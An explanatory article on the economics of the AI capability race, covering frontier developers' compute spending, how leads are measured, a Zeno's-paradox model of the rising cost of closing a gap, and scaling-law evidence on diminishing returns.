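# The AI capability race: rising spending for a shrinking lead

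## Frontier developers, their spending and what a lead means

The AI capability race is a contest among a few companies to build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A frontier developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability available. Its largest expense is compute. The term refers to the computing work that trains, tests and runs its models, and also to the chips that do this work. Compute bills have multiplied every year since 2023. Anthropic, one of the companies now in the lead, spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Data Insights*, an ongoing series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

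The spending has not given any developer a secure lead. When one releases the best model, a rival usually has something comparable out within months. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) reported that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on Epoch AI's capability index in late November 2026. Developers are therefore spending several times more each year on a lead that rivals keep closing. Either a lead of a few months is worth tens of billions of dollars, or developers are paying for something besides the lead.

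### The competitors

As of December 2026, the three leading companies are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and its GPT models) and Google, whose DeepMind laboratory builds Gemini. Google's position is the least secure. Parekh calls the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios, in *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (August 2026), reported setbacks with Gemini and the departure of senior Google researchers, including its chief scientist. Google does have plenty of chips, though. Epoch AI estimated DeepMind's compute in late 2025 at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a common unit based on an Nvidia chip. For OpenAI, it estimated about 1.7 million from the power capacity of the company's data centres.

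Meta and SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, are behind them. Both have spent heavily to catch up. Meta put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, and SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. In August, SpaceX's Grok 4.6 scored about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a widely watched composite of tests. Even so, a portfolio manager told Axios that neither company had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a Meta employee said much the same of Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also have stronger models that they have not released, so a tie between public models can make a competitor look closer to them than it is.

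Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). Many of them release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model) so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Developers of closed models keep them on servers they control and charge customers for access. The split between open and closed models does not exactly match the split between Chinese and other developers. Meta has released an open-weight model small enough for a laptop, and Alibaba has shown signs of turning towards closed releases.

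The Chinese companies work with far less money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls them "compute-poor" and reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

### Where the money goes

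A frontier developer has four main costs: experiments, final training runs, inference and staff. Experiments are training runs and tests that try out new methods, data and designs. Customers never see most of these experiments. A final training run produces the model that the developer releases. Inference means running a finished model to respond to users.

Company accounts usually lump experiments and final runs together as research and development (R&D) compute. Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of three developers on that basis:

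| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | counted with staff | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column is less reliable than the other two because it comes from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year, while MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares. Still, R&D compute is the largest identified item in every column, and the two Chinese companies each spent several times their revenue on it alone.

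By 2026, compute cost far more than staff. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and $1.7 billion on staff, against revenue of $17 billion, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

Most R&D compute goes to experiments, and only a small part goes to the final training runs of released models. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on R&D and $2 billion on inference, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI analysis. Most of the $5 billion probably paid for experiments and for models that OpenAI never released.

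The reason lies in how research on these models works. Researchers come up with ideas and write the code to try them, and compute runs the trials. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that each is only as useful as the other allows: without compute, researchers cannot find out which of their ideas work. A simple formula that Tadepalli takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes the dependence explicit:

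software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If a developer doubles its research labour but buys no more chips, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the pace, it has to double its compute as well. The exact exponents are debatable, but under any formula of this general form, even a developer with brilliant staff has a reason to keep buying chips.

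The trials also have to be large. A method that helps a small model may do little for a big one, and Epoch AI notes that developers often need a lot of compute just to check whether an algorithm scales. Some innovations, including the Transformer design behind modern language models, save more compute as training runs grow, so small trials would undervalue them. An idea that fails can cost as much to test as one that works. Even MiniMax and Z.ai, which can learn from what the leaders have already done, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

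Anthropic estimated that in the week of July 13–20, 2026, safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute and research carried out by AI systems used about 12%, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

### How fast the bills grow

Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Anthropic's figures for 2025 and 2026 fit its trend closely. It spent $433 million in 2023, and fourfold annual growth would have brought that to $6.9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's breakdown for that year has $6.8 billion of R&D and inference compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Adding the third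 quarter, and assuming that the fourth only equals it, brings the 2026 total to about $28.7 billion, a little over four times the 2025 figure.

OpenAI started from a higher base, spending $7 billion in 2024. It has committed roughly $50 billion for 2026, which Epoch AI describes as about triple its 2025 budget.

These totals overstate what the developers pay to stay ahead, because they include the cost of serving customers, which rises with sales and would exist without a race. According to Downing, serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went to R&D. On those figures, Anthropic still spent more on R&D compute in those six months than in all of 2025.

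Higher prices account for some of the increase too. Anthropic got about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. A fourfold rise in spending is therefore not a reliable measure of growth in computing.

A bigger budget does not always produce a better model. Anthropic had far less compute than OpenAI in 2025 and is on course to spend less in 2026, yet the two companies were level on the capability index at the end of November.

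### Two measures of a lead

The usual way to measure how far one model is ahead of another is with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a score, such as the percentage of mathematics questions that a model answers correctly. A benchmark cannot separate two models once both score close to 100%. Parekh recounts that the tests that mattered for OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 had nothing left to measure by the time of GPT-4. Any single benchmark also covers only a narrow range of skills.

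The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to solve both problems. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, so that old and new models sit on the same scale. The index shares some weaknesses with the benchmarks it combines. A developer can tune a model to popular benchmarks, which makes it appear closer to the frontier than it is in ordinary use. Epoch AI suspects that this is more common among distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of stronger ones.

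A lead can be expressed in points or in time. The lead in points is the difference between the leader's and the follower's scores on a given day. The lead in time is how many months ago the leader reached the follower's current score. A related measure, catch-up time, is the number of months between the leader's release of a model and the follower's release of one as capable.

A lead can shrink in months while growing in points, or the reverse. On an invented index, the leader gains 1 point a month and a follower is 10 months behind, so the lead is 10 points. If the leader is gaining 3 points a month some years later and the follower is 6 months behind, the lead has grown to 18 points. If the leader is instead gaining half a point a month and the follower is 12 months behind, the lead has narrowed to 6 points.

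The general relation is:

lead in score = lead in months × the leader's average monthly gain over those months

So the two measures move together only while the frontier advances at a steady speed, and there is evidence that it does not. OpenAI has published an internal measure of how well its base models predict text, which barely improved between late 2023 and 2025 and then improved sharply in 2026. Parekh estimates from OpenAI's chart that the pace in 2026 was roughly fifteen times that of the three years before. The measure covers only one company's models, and its units are not ECI points. But if the frontier's speed changed by anything like that much, the same facts could lead to headlines that followers are closing in and headlines that leaders are pulling away.

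A customer choosing a model today cares about the difference in what the models can do, which the lead in score reflects more closely than the lead in months does. An investor who wants to know how long a new model will earn a premium needs the lead in months.

### Stancil's bonfire

The technology writer Benn Stancil raised this worry early, in his 2024 essay "Do AI Companies Work?" He compared companies that sell access to language models with cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, which rent out computers. Cloud providers are protected by their physical infrastructure, because a few departing executives cannot build a worldwide network of data centres in 18 months. For model vendors, Stancil considered brand, customer inertia and the applications built on their models as possible protections, and finally an "ever-growing bonfire of cash" that keeps their models slightly ahead of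 a hundred competitors. On this view, a vendor can never stop spending, because it would soon be selling an inferior product.

Since then spending has grown as Stancil feared, but so has revenue. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion a year during 2025, and OpenAI's tripled to an annual rate of over $40 billion by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

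In *Leaderbored* (2026), Benn Stancil still holds that rivals soon match any model, but he now thinks that AI companies resemble cloud providers after all, with their computers as their only lasting defence. He also argues that the lead keeps changing hands because chips are scarce. A developer with the best model attracts so many customers that it has to move chips from training to inference, while its rivals, with fewer customers to serve, put theirs into training and overtake it. Stancil sees this pattern in how attention passed from OpenAI to Google, then to Anthropic, and in spring 2026 back to OpenAI.

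Anthropic's accounts only partly fit that story. Most of its compute went to R&D in the first half of 2026, even though, according to Stancil, the company struggled in some of those months to find enough computers for its customers. In the third quarter it was renting $5 billion of short-term capacity at a premium, which suggests that a leader with enough money can keep its research going through a shortage by paying more per chip.

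## A model in which each halving of the gap costs more

Whether a developer can keep spending like this depends on how fast the cost of the next advance rises and how much that advance is worth. A simple model, based on Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise, describes this relationship exactly.

### Zeno's race

Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher born in about 490 BCE, imagined a fast runner chasing a slow one who has a head start. Each time the fast runner reaches the place where the slow one was, the slow one has moved on a little. Zeno concluded that the fast runner never catches up. His book has not survived, but Aristotle summarised the argument in the *Physics*, giving its conclusion as "the slower must always hold a lead" in the English text hosted by IntraText. The fast runner is traditionally Achilles. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno’s Paradoxes*,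 the slow one became a tortoise only later, in the work of the commentator Simplicius.

Infinitely many stages need not take infinitely long. *The Fallacy in the Paradox of Achilles and the Tortoise* (Feng, 2023) treats the chase as a geometric series, a sum in which each term is a fixed multiple of the one before. If the tortoise starts 1 kilometre ahead and Achilles runs twice as fast, he covers 1 kilometre to reach its starting point, then half a kilometre, then a quarter, and so on. The total gets arbitrarily close to 2 kilometres but never exceeds it, so Achilles draws level at the 2-kilometre mark after a finite time. He catches up only because he is faster. If the two ran at the same speed, every stage would be 1 kilometre long and the total would grow without limit.

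In the Dichotomy, another of Zeno's paradoxes, a runner approaches a fixed goal by covering half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the Achilles with a stationary target, and the fractions 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … add up to 1. The Dichotomy fits the model below better than the Achilles does, because in the model's simplest form a follower approaches a frontier that does not move.

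An AI developer that keeps halving its distance to the leader resembles Zeno's runner, except that its scarce resource is money rather than time. Each of the runner's stages takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is finite. The developer's stages may instead become more expensive as the gap narrows, so its total spending may have no limit.

### The follower's bill

The model is an illustration with invented numbers, and it rests entirely on the assumptions given here. Its nearest published relative is in Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on pausing AI development. Gan's follower is a country that trails an AI leader and advances in two ways. Its own research adds capability each month, and knowledge that leaks from the leader closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. Leakage alone would be a Dichotomy in time. At Gan's rate of 10.6% a month, the gap to a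 leader that had halted would halve about every six and a half months and never reach zero. The follower's own research carries it over the last stretch, so a follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to draw level with a halted leader. (Gan took the six and twelve months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the leakage rate to them, so none of these numbers is a measurement.)

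Gan's equations describe how long catching up takes, but not what each part of it costs. The model in this section assigns a cost to each halving of the gap and does not include how long the halving takes.

Let the gap at the start be g months. One step halves it, so after n steps the gap is g/2^n. The steps count from 0. Step 0 takes the gap from g to g/2 and costs c, and each later step costs r times as much as the one before:

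cost of step n = c·r^n

The number r is the cost ratio. To find the total S for the first N steps, write out the sum, multiply it by r and subtract the original:

S = c + c·r + c·r² + … + c·r^(N−1)

r·S − S = c·r^N − c

S = c·(r^N − 1)/(r − 1)

The last line holds for any r except 1. When r is exactly 1, every step costs c and the total is simply N·c.

If r is below 1, r^N shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the total approaches c/(1 − r). If c is $1 billion and r is 1/2, all the halvings together cost $2 billion. As Achilles catches the tortoise, the follower closes the gap completely, and it does so on a finite budget.

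If r equals 1, the total cost has no upper limit, so no finite budget closes the gap completely. In practice this hardly matters, because ten halvings at $1 billion each would cut a 16-month gap to about eleven hours.

If r is above 1, the bills themselves grow without limit. At r = 3, each new step costs twice as much as everything the follower has spent so far, plus another c. A fixed budget B then buys the largest whole number of steps N that satisfies

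N ≤ ln(1 + (r − 1)·B/c) / ln r

Because of the logarithm, large increases in the budget pay for only a few more steps. The table starts from a gap of 16 months and a first step that costs $1 billion.

| Cost ratio r | Cost of closing the gap completely | Gap left after $10 billion | Gap left after $100 billion | Gap left after $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $2 billion | none | none | none |
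| 1 | no finite sum | about 11 hours | practically none | practically none |
| 2 | no finite sum | 2 months | about a week | about a day |
| 3 | no finite sum | 4 months | 1 month | about a week |

When the cost ratio r is above 1, the follower has to multiply its total spending by roughly r to halve the gap once more. At r = 3, a follower with a hundred times as much money as another gets only four more halvings. Even so, the richer follower is a week behind the leader when the poorer one is four months behind. Whether that difference is worth the extra $990 billion is a separate question.

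Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that each addition of compute improves a model less than the one before, which is a reason to expect r to exceed 1 in AI. They also conclude that models with small budgets will come close to the best models, which seems to contradict an endless chase. Diminishing returns can lead to both results, because they make the follower's last steps expensive but also slow the leader down. A model with a stationary frontier captures only the effect on the follower.

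### When the follower stops

A follower may be able to afford a step and still be better off not taking it. Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* gives the example of supersonic airliners, which could halve the duration of a transatlantic flight, but the time saved was not worth the extra cost and inconvenience. Raffel wonders whether language models will follow a similar path.

To turn this into a rule, let step 0 be worth V to the follower and let each later step be worth w times the one before, so that step n is worth V·w^n. The number w is the value ratio. The follower continues while the next step is worth more than it costs:

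c·r^n < V·w^n, or equivalently (r/w)^n < V/c

V/c measures how worthwhile the first step is, and r/w measures how quickly later steps become less worthwhile. Suppose the first step is worth taking, so V/c is greater than 1. If w is at least as large as r, the left side of the inequality never exceeds 1, so every later step is also worth taking and the race lasts indefinitely.

"Indefinitely" refers to the number of steps. Total spending may still be finite, since with r below 1 the endless sequence costs only c/(1 − r). With r above 1, an indefinite race requires the value of each step to keep rising without limit. No market of a fixed size can provide that, so the race could continue only while the market kept growing.

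If w is smaller than r, the follower stops after ln(V/c)/ln(r/w) steps, rounded up to a whole number. Once one step isn't worth its cost, no later step is either, so the follower loses nothing by looking only one step ahead.

In this example, the gap is 16 months, the first step costs $1 billion, the cost ratio is 3, and each month closed is worth $10 billion in the market. Each step closes half as many months as the one before, so w is 1/2.

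| Step | Gap before and after | Cost | Worth | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 to 8 months | $1 billion | $80 billion | +$79 billion |
| 1 | 8 to 4 months | $3 billion | $40 billion | +$37 billion |
| 2 | 4 to 2 months | $9 billion | $20 billion | +$11 billion |
| 3 | 2 to 1 months | $27 billion | $10 billion | −$17 billion |

The follower stops after three steps, when it has spent $13 billion and is 2 months behind. It still has money and has benefited from narrowing the gap, but it has no reason to close the rest.

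If the developer had taken the fourth step anyway, the mistake would not have been obvious from its accounts. The four steps together would have cost $40 billion and been worth $150 billion, so the programme as a whole would still have looked very profitable. A developer's overall profit is therefore poor evidence of whether its latest spending increase was worthwhile.

The stopping point barely depends on the size of the market. If each month were worth $60 billion instead of $10 billion, the follower would take only one more step. The value ratio, w, matters much more. With the first step's worth held at $80 billion, the follower takes four steps at w = 1, where going from 2 months behind to 1 is worth as much as going from 16 to 8. It takes eleven steps at w = 2 and never stops at w = 3. The eleventh step at w = 2 would cost $59 trillion, so the follower would run out of money long before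 reaching the stopping point.

A value ratio above 1 is plausible. It would describe a market where customers all want the best model and pay little for one that is nearly as good, so most of the value comes from closing the last month of the gap.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar rule for two competing firms, except that the firms weigh progress against the risk of disaster instead of against spending. In their model, a firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that expects its rival to stand still keeps going as long as the proportional rate at which a little more progress raises its profits is higher than the rate at which disaster threatens. Most of the paper is about how the two firms respond to each other, whereas the follower in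 the model here has no one to respond to.

### The leader's version

A leader pays for each new generation of models and earns a premium until a follower matches it. Suppose that its spending triples from one generation to the next while the catch-up time halves. If the premium has to cover the whole bill, the leader must earn its spending back within the catch-up time:

| Generation | Spending | Catch-up time | Earnings needed per month of lead |
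|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 16 months | $62.5 million |
| 2 | $3 billion | 8 months | $375 million |
| 3 | $9 billion | 4 months | $2.25 billion |
| 4 | $27 billion | 2 months | $13.5 billion |

The last column rises sixfold with each generation, because three times as much money must be recovered in half the time. It rises 216-fold from the first generation to the fourth.

Each row is a new model, which followers match sooner than they matched its predecessor. The spending figures are the same as the follower's costs in the earlier example, but the halvings in that example came from one follower's repeated efforts to approach a fixed frontier.

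The assumption that a model must pay for itself during its lead is partly right but too strict. Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy quoted in Willison (2026), says that developers recoup a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competition squeezes their margins. They may recoup the rest later, at lower margins. If a leader earned half its money back after followers had caught up, every figure in the last column would be half as large. The figures would still rise sixfold per generation, unless the share earned later also grew.

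Ball complained about release delays, and the table shows why they would matter more as leads shorten. If followers keep working during a two-week delay, the delay uses up about 3% of a 16-month lead and about a quarter of a 2-month one.

A developer's earnings could rise sixfold from one generation to the next at least once, given that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose ninefold during 2025. But that figure covers all of its revenue, including sales it would have made without being ahead, and new generations now arrive more than once a year. Four sixfold jumps in a row would multiply earnings by almost 1,300.

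The halving of the catch-up time is based on a pattern that Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* for SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm. They divided the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and timed how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the agent era, it took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Only the 4.8-month figure is close to half of 8.5, and three eras give only two ratios between one era's catch-up time and the next.

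Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and at four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026, so it does not show a halving. It measures the average distance behind a moving frontier, whereas Cloutier and colleagues timed how long it took to catch up with particular models, so both could be right. If the catch-up time stayed at four months while spending tripled, the leader would need to earn three times as much per month with each generation, instead of six times as much.

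### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is that the real frontier moves. In the worked example, the follower spends $13 billion to get within 2 months of the leader. If it then stops work and the leader carries on, it will be 14 months behind a year later, so it has to keep spending to hold its position.

The gap does not shrink to zero even if the follower keeps halving it, because the leader keeps advancing. If the leader gains one month during every step, a gap of 16 months becomes 9, then 5.5, then 3.75, and eventually levels off at 2. From then on, the follower has to halve the gap at every step just to keep it at 2 months.

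Gan derives the same kind of resting point for a follower that learns from the leader. With the leader advancing at a steady speed v, the follower's own research at speed a, and leakage closing a share δ of the gap each month, the gap tends towards

(v − a)/δ

Suppose, on an invented scale, that the leader gains 2 points a month, the follower gains 1 point a month from its own research, and leakage closes a tenth of the gap each month. The gap settles at 10 points whether it starts at 5 or 50, because at that distance leakage gives the follower the extra point a month it needs to match the leader's pace. If the leader's rate, v, falls below the follower's own research rate, a, the resting point is negative, which means the follower eventually overtakes the leader. Both must spend to keep the gap steady, but the basic model leaves out those costs.

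Overtaking is impossible in the model because half of a positive gap is still positive. Zeno's argument has the same limit. Feng notes that it becomes correct if the words "before the catch-up time" are added, because Zeno's stages describe only the part of the race in which Achilles is behind. But AI developers do pass each other. In a sample of weekly revenue, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) counts eleven changes of the top-earning developer. Most must have been short-lived, because Anthropic was on top in 106 of the 116 weeks.

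Leapfrogging also costs less than the formula implies if followers do not have to pay for the leader's discoveries. Epoch AI describes how discoveries spread as researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct methods from public information. It also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which developers put their effort into reproducing a result once another developer has shown that it is possible. A follower that saves on research this way has more to spend on its own innovation. Since the 1980s, economists have modelled both leapfrogging in research races and the opposite tendency, in which a firm that falls behind becomes discouraged and gives up. Fudenberg and Koh trace both to work by Fudenberg and co-authors in 1983 and by Harris and Vickers in 1985 and 1987.

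In a race with more than two firms, the value of a step, V, also depends on how many followers take it. If four followers all come within two months of the leader, they have to share the customers that the example gave to one. A follower that expected its step to be worth $20 billion may find that it is worth only $5 billion by the time it catches up. The revenue sample suggests roughly this kind of competition, though among only a few firms. Three developers each held more than 5% of paid revenue throughout the sample's last year. In the final quarter, the Herfindahl index (the sum of the squared market shares) averaged 0.35, about what three firms of equal size would produce.

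The model also assumes that every step works. If each attempt instead succeeds half the time and the follower pays again after each failure, the expected costs in the worked example double to $2, $6, $18 and $54 billion. The follower still takes three steps, although the third is now worth barely more than it costs. If only one attempt in three succeeds, the follower takes two steps. Not knowing r is probably a worse problem than failed attempts. A follower that expects a cost ratio of 2 would plan four steps for $15 billion. If the ratio turns out to be 3, the same four steps cost $40 billion, and the follower learns this only as it spends the money.

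Finally, the model has no finish line, so a lead is worth only what it earns while it lasts. An essay in Lawfare argues that the real contest has no finish line either, and gives this as one reason to distrust the word "race". The other is that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its rivals too. Google, for instance, published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Gan's model, by contrast, has an end point, which is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader can reach it before a faster follower catches up. If arriving first at such a point decided everything, the last month of the gap would be worth far more than all the earlier ones, w would be very large, and under the stopping rule a follower should continue at almost any price.

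### What the evidence has to supply

Determining which of these cases describes AI requires measuring the quantities in the model. The two ratios matter most because they compound with every step, while c and V enter only once.

- **The cost of a step (c) and the cost ratio (r).** Total budgets are a poor substitute, since they cover much besides catching up.
- **The contribution of leaked knowledge.** The more of a follower's progress comes from the leader's discoveries, the less its own spending reveals about the cost of reaching the frontier unaided.
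- **The worth of a step (V) and the value ratio (w).** The crucial comparison is between a follower that moves from two months behind to one and a follower that moves from sixteen to eight.
- **The speed of the frontier.** It determines what a developer has to spend each year to keep its place.
- **The trend in catch-up time.** A steady four months and a halving in every generation lead to very different bills for the leader.
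- **Earnings after the lead has gone.** If a model still sells well once others have matched it, the leader can live with a short lead.
- **The money that developers can raise.** A follower may run out of it while the next step would still pay.

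## Why the next gain in capability costs more than the last

The best evidence on the cost ratio r comes from scaling laws, equations that relate a model's prediction error to the compute used to train it. They imply that each improvement takes much more compute than the last. The cost in money rises less, because chips and training methods keep improving. How much it rises depends mostly on how long a developer is willing to wait.

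### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss measures how poorly it predicts text that it has not seen before. The lower the probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the higher the loss. The basic scaling law is

L = A·C^(−α) + L0

L is the loss and C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict human writing perfectly. The other term, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its overall size, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

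*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, uses A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7, based on DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" experiments. With these values, a training run of 10^20 operations, which the paper prices at $1,000, has a reducible loss of 0.85 and a total loss of 2.55.

To halve the reducible loss, a developer has to multiply its compute by some factor k for which k^(−α) = 1/2. That gives

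k = 2^(1/α)

At α = 0.155, k is about 87, so one halving takes about 87 times the original compute, two take about 7,700 times, and three take about 670,000 times. With an older estimate, α = 0.057, one halving takes about 190,000 times the original compute.

Later researchers traced the older estimate partly to the small size of the models behind it, but newer measurements do not all agree with 0.155 either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.093 and cites another study with values from 0.092 to 0.106. With those exponents, one halving requires roughly 700 to 1,900 times the compute. The studies used different text and split it into tokens differently, so there may be no single true value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, treats the scaling law as a local fit to data rather than a universal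 theorem.

Test scores show diminishing returns too. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected how often programs written by a model would pass their tests at different training budgets. Increasing the budget from $10 million to $100 million would raise the pass rate from about 65% to 75%. A budget of $1 billion would raise it to only 80%, and $1 trillion to 90%. Record scores had already exceeded those projections because people had found better ways to use existing models.

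L0 corresponds to the fixed goal in Zeno's Dichotomy, and the reducible loss corresponds to the distance left to run. If the price of compute stayed constant, each halving of the reducible loss would cost 87 times as much as the one before, so r would be 87.

The compute a developer needs grows without limit as its loss approaches L0. Matching a rival that has stopped takes a finite amount, no more than the rival used. Suppose that both use the same methods, that the follower can add compute to an earlier run, and that its reducible loss is twice the leader's. It has then used about 1% as much compute as the leader. Halving the gap in loss takes another 6% of the leader's total, and the next four halvings take 16%, 23%, 21% and 14%. The second halving takes about 2.7 times as much compute as the first, but from the fourth on, each takes less than the one before. So if a follower's compute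 needs keep rising without end, it is because the leader keeps improving.

### The price of hurry

A dollar buys more compute every year, and better methods get more out of it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume that the operations a dollar buys grow by a factor of 1.4 a year. Better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying compute by a further 2.8. A developer with a fixed budget therefore sees its effective compute grow by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year, and it reaches the 87-fold increase in

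ln 87 / ln 3.92 ≈ 3.3 years

The leaders shorten that wait by spending more. The compute in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, and Epoch AI finds about the same rate since 2020. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4, so spending grows 3.57-fold a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bills are growing at similar rates, about threefold and fourfold. With all three factors combined, the leaders' effective compute grows 14-fold a year. At that rate, they halve the reducible loss in about 1.7 years, while their budget grows about ninefold.

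The developer with the fixed budget makes the same improvement, later, for no more than it paid for the last one. More generally, if a developer takes T years over a halving, its cost ratio is

r = 2^(1/α) / 3.92^T

| Time taken over one halving | Cost ratio r |
|---|---|
| None | 87 |
| 1 year | 22 |
| 1.7 years (the leaders' pace) | 9 |
| 2 years | 6 |
| 3 years | 1.5 |
| 3.3 years (fixed budget) | 1 |

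The cost ratio is therefore above 1 largely because developers are in a hurry. If competition allowed, a developer could bring it down to 1 by waiting an extra year and a half for each halving.

Waiting helps only while hardware and methods keep improving. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) interprets diminishing returns mainly as a need for repeated doublings of efficiency to sustain steady progress. At α = 0.155, each halving of the reducible loss takes about six and a half doublings, and any that engineers do not achieve must come from higher spending. If hardware stopped improving, the leaders' cost ratio would rise from 9 to 12 at the same growth in spending. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) concludes that fivefold annual growth in training budgets would then be faster than is profitable.

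The calculation also leaves out the cost of developing better methods, although most R&D compute goes to the experiments behind them. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* estimates that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If experiments grow in proportion to final runs, r stays the same and only the amounts spent change. If good ideas are getting harder to find, experiments will grow faster than final runs, and r will be higher than the scaling law suggests.

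### A growing budget against a fixed one

*Meek Models* compares a leader whose budget grows 3.57-fold a year with a developer that spends the same amount every year. Both start with compute C0, and both benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms. After t years, the difference between their losses is

ΔL = A·(3.92^t·C0)^(−α) − A·(14^t·C0)^(−α)

L0 cancels out, because both developers face the same floor. With a starting budget of $1,000, the formula gives these values:

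| Year | Leader's budget | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The leader removes about 34% of its remaining reducible loss each year, and the fixed-budget developer about 19%. At first both percentages apply to the same amount, so the leader pulls away. After a few years the leader has little left to remove, and 34% of a small number is less than 19% of a larger one. The difference peaks when the two yearly reductions are equal, at

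t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α·ln 3.57)

That is about 3.3 years. (A fixed budget coincidentally needs almost the same time for one halving.) With the older exponent of 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

Year 0 is when the smaller budget was enough to train a state-of-the-art model. GPT-2, for example, cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, so the leaders' advantage over a developer that still spends that much should have peaked in the early to mid-2020s.

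The gap shrinks only when it is measured by subtracting one loss from the other. By year 10 the other developer's reducible loss is about seven times the leader's, and that ratio keeps growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by some of the same researchers, calls a measure "meek" if the gap on it eventually closes and "mighty" if it does not. It proves that any measure with an upper limit is meek, and that one without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly.

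Their example is two software engineers. One gives an AI agent tasks of a fixed length and wants as few failures as possible. Since success cannot exceed 100%, the cheaper model eventually does almost as well as the best. The other wants the agent to handle longer and longer tasks. Task length has no upper limit, so the best model stays ahead. The success rate and the task length an agent can handle can both follow from the same error rate per step.

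Capability indexes such as the ECI tend to rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. On such an index, a leader whose spending keeps growing faster gains the same number of points on a fixed-budget rival every year. So the formula in *Meek Models* does not predict that a lead in ECI points will shrink. How much a small difference in loss is worth to customers is a separate question.

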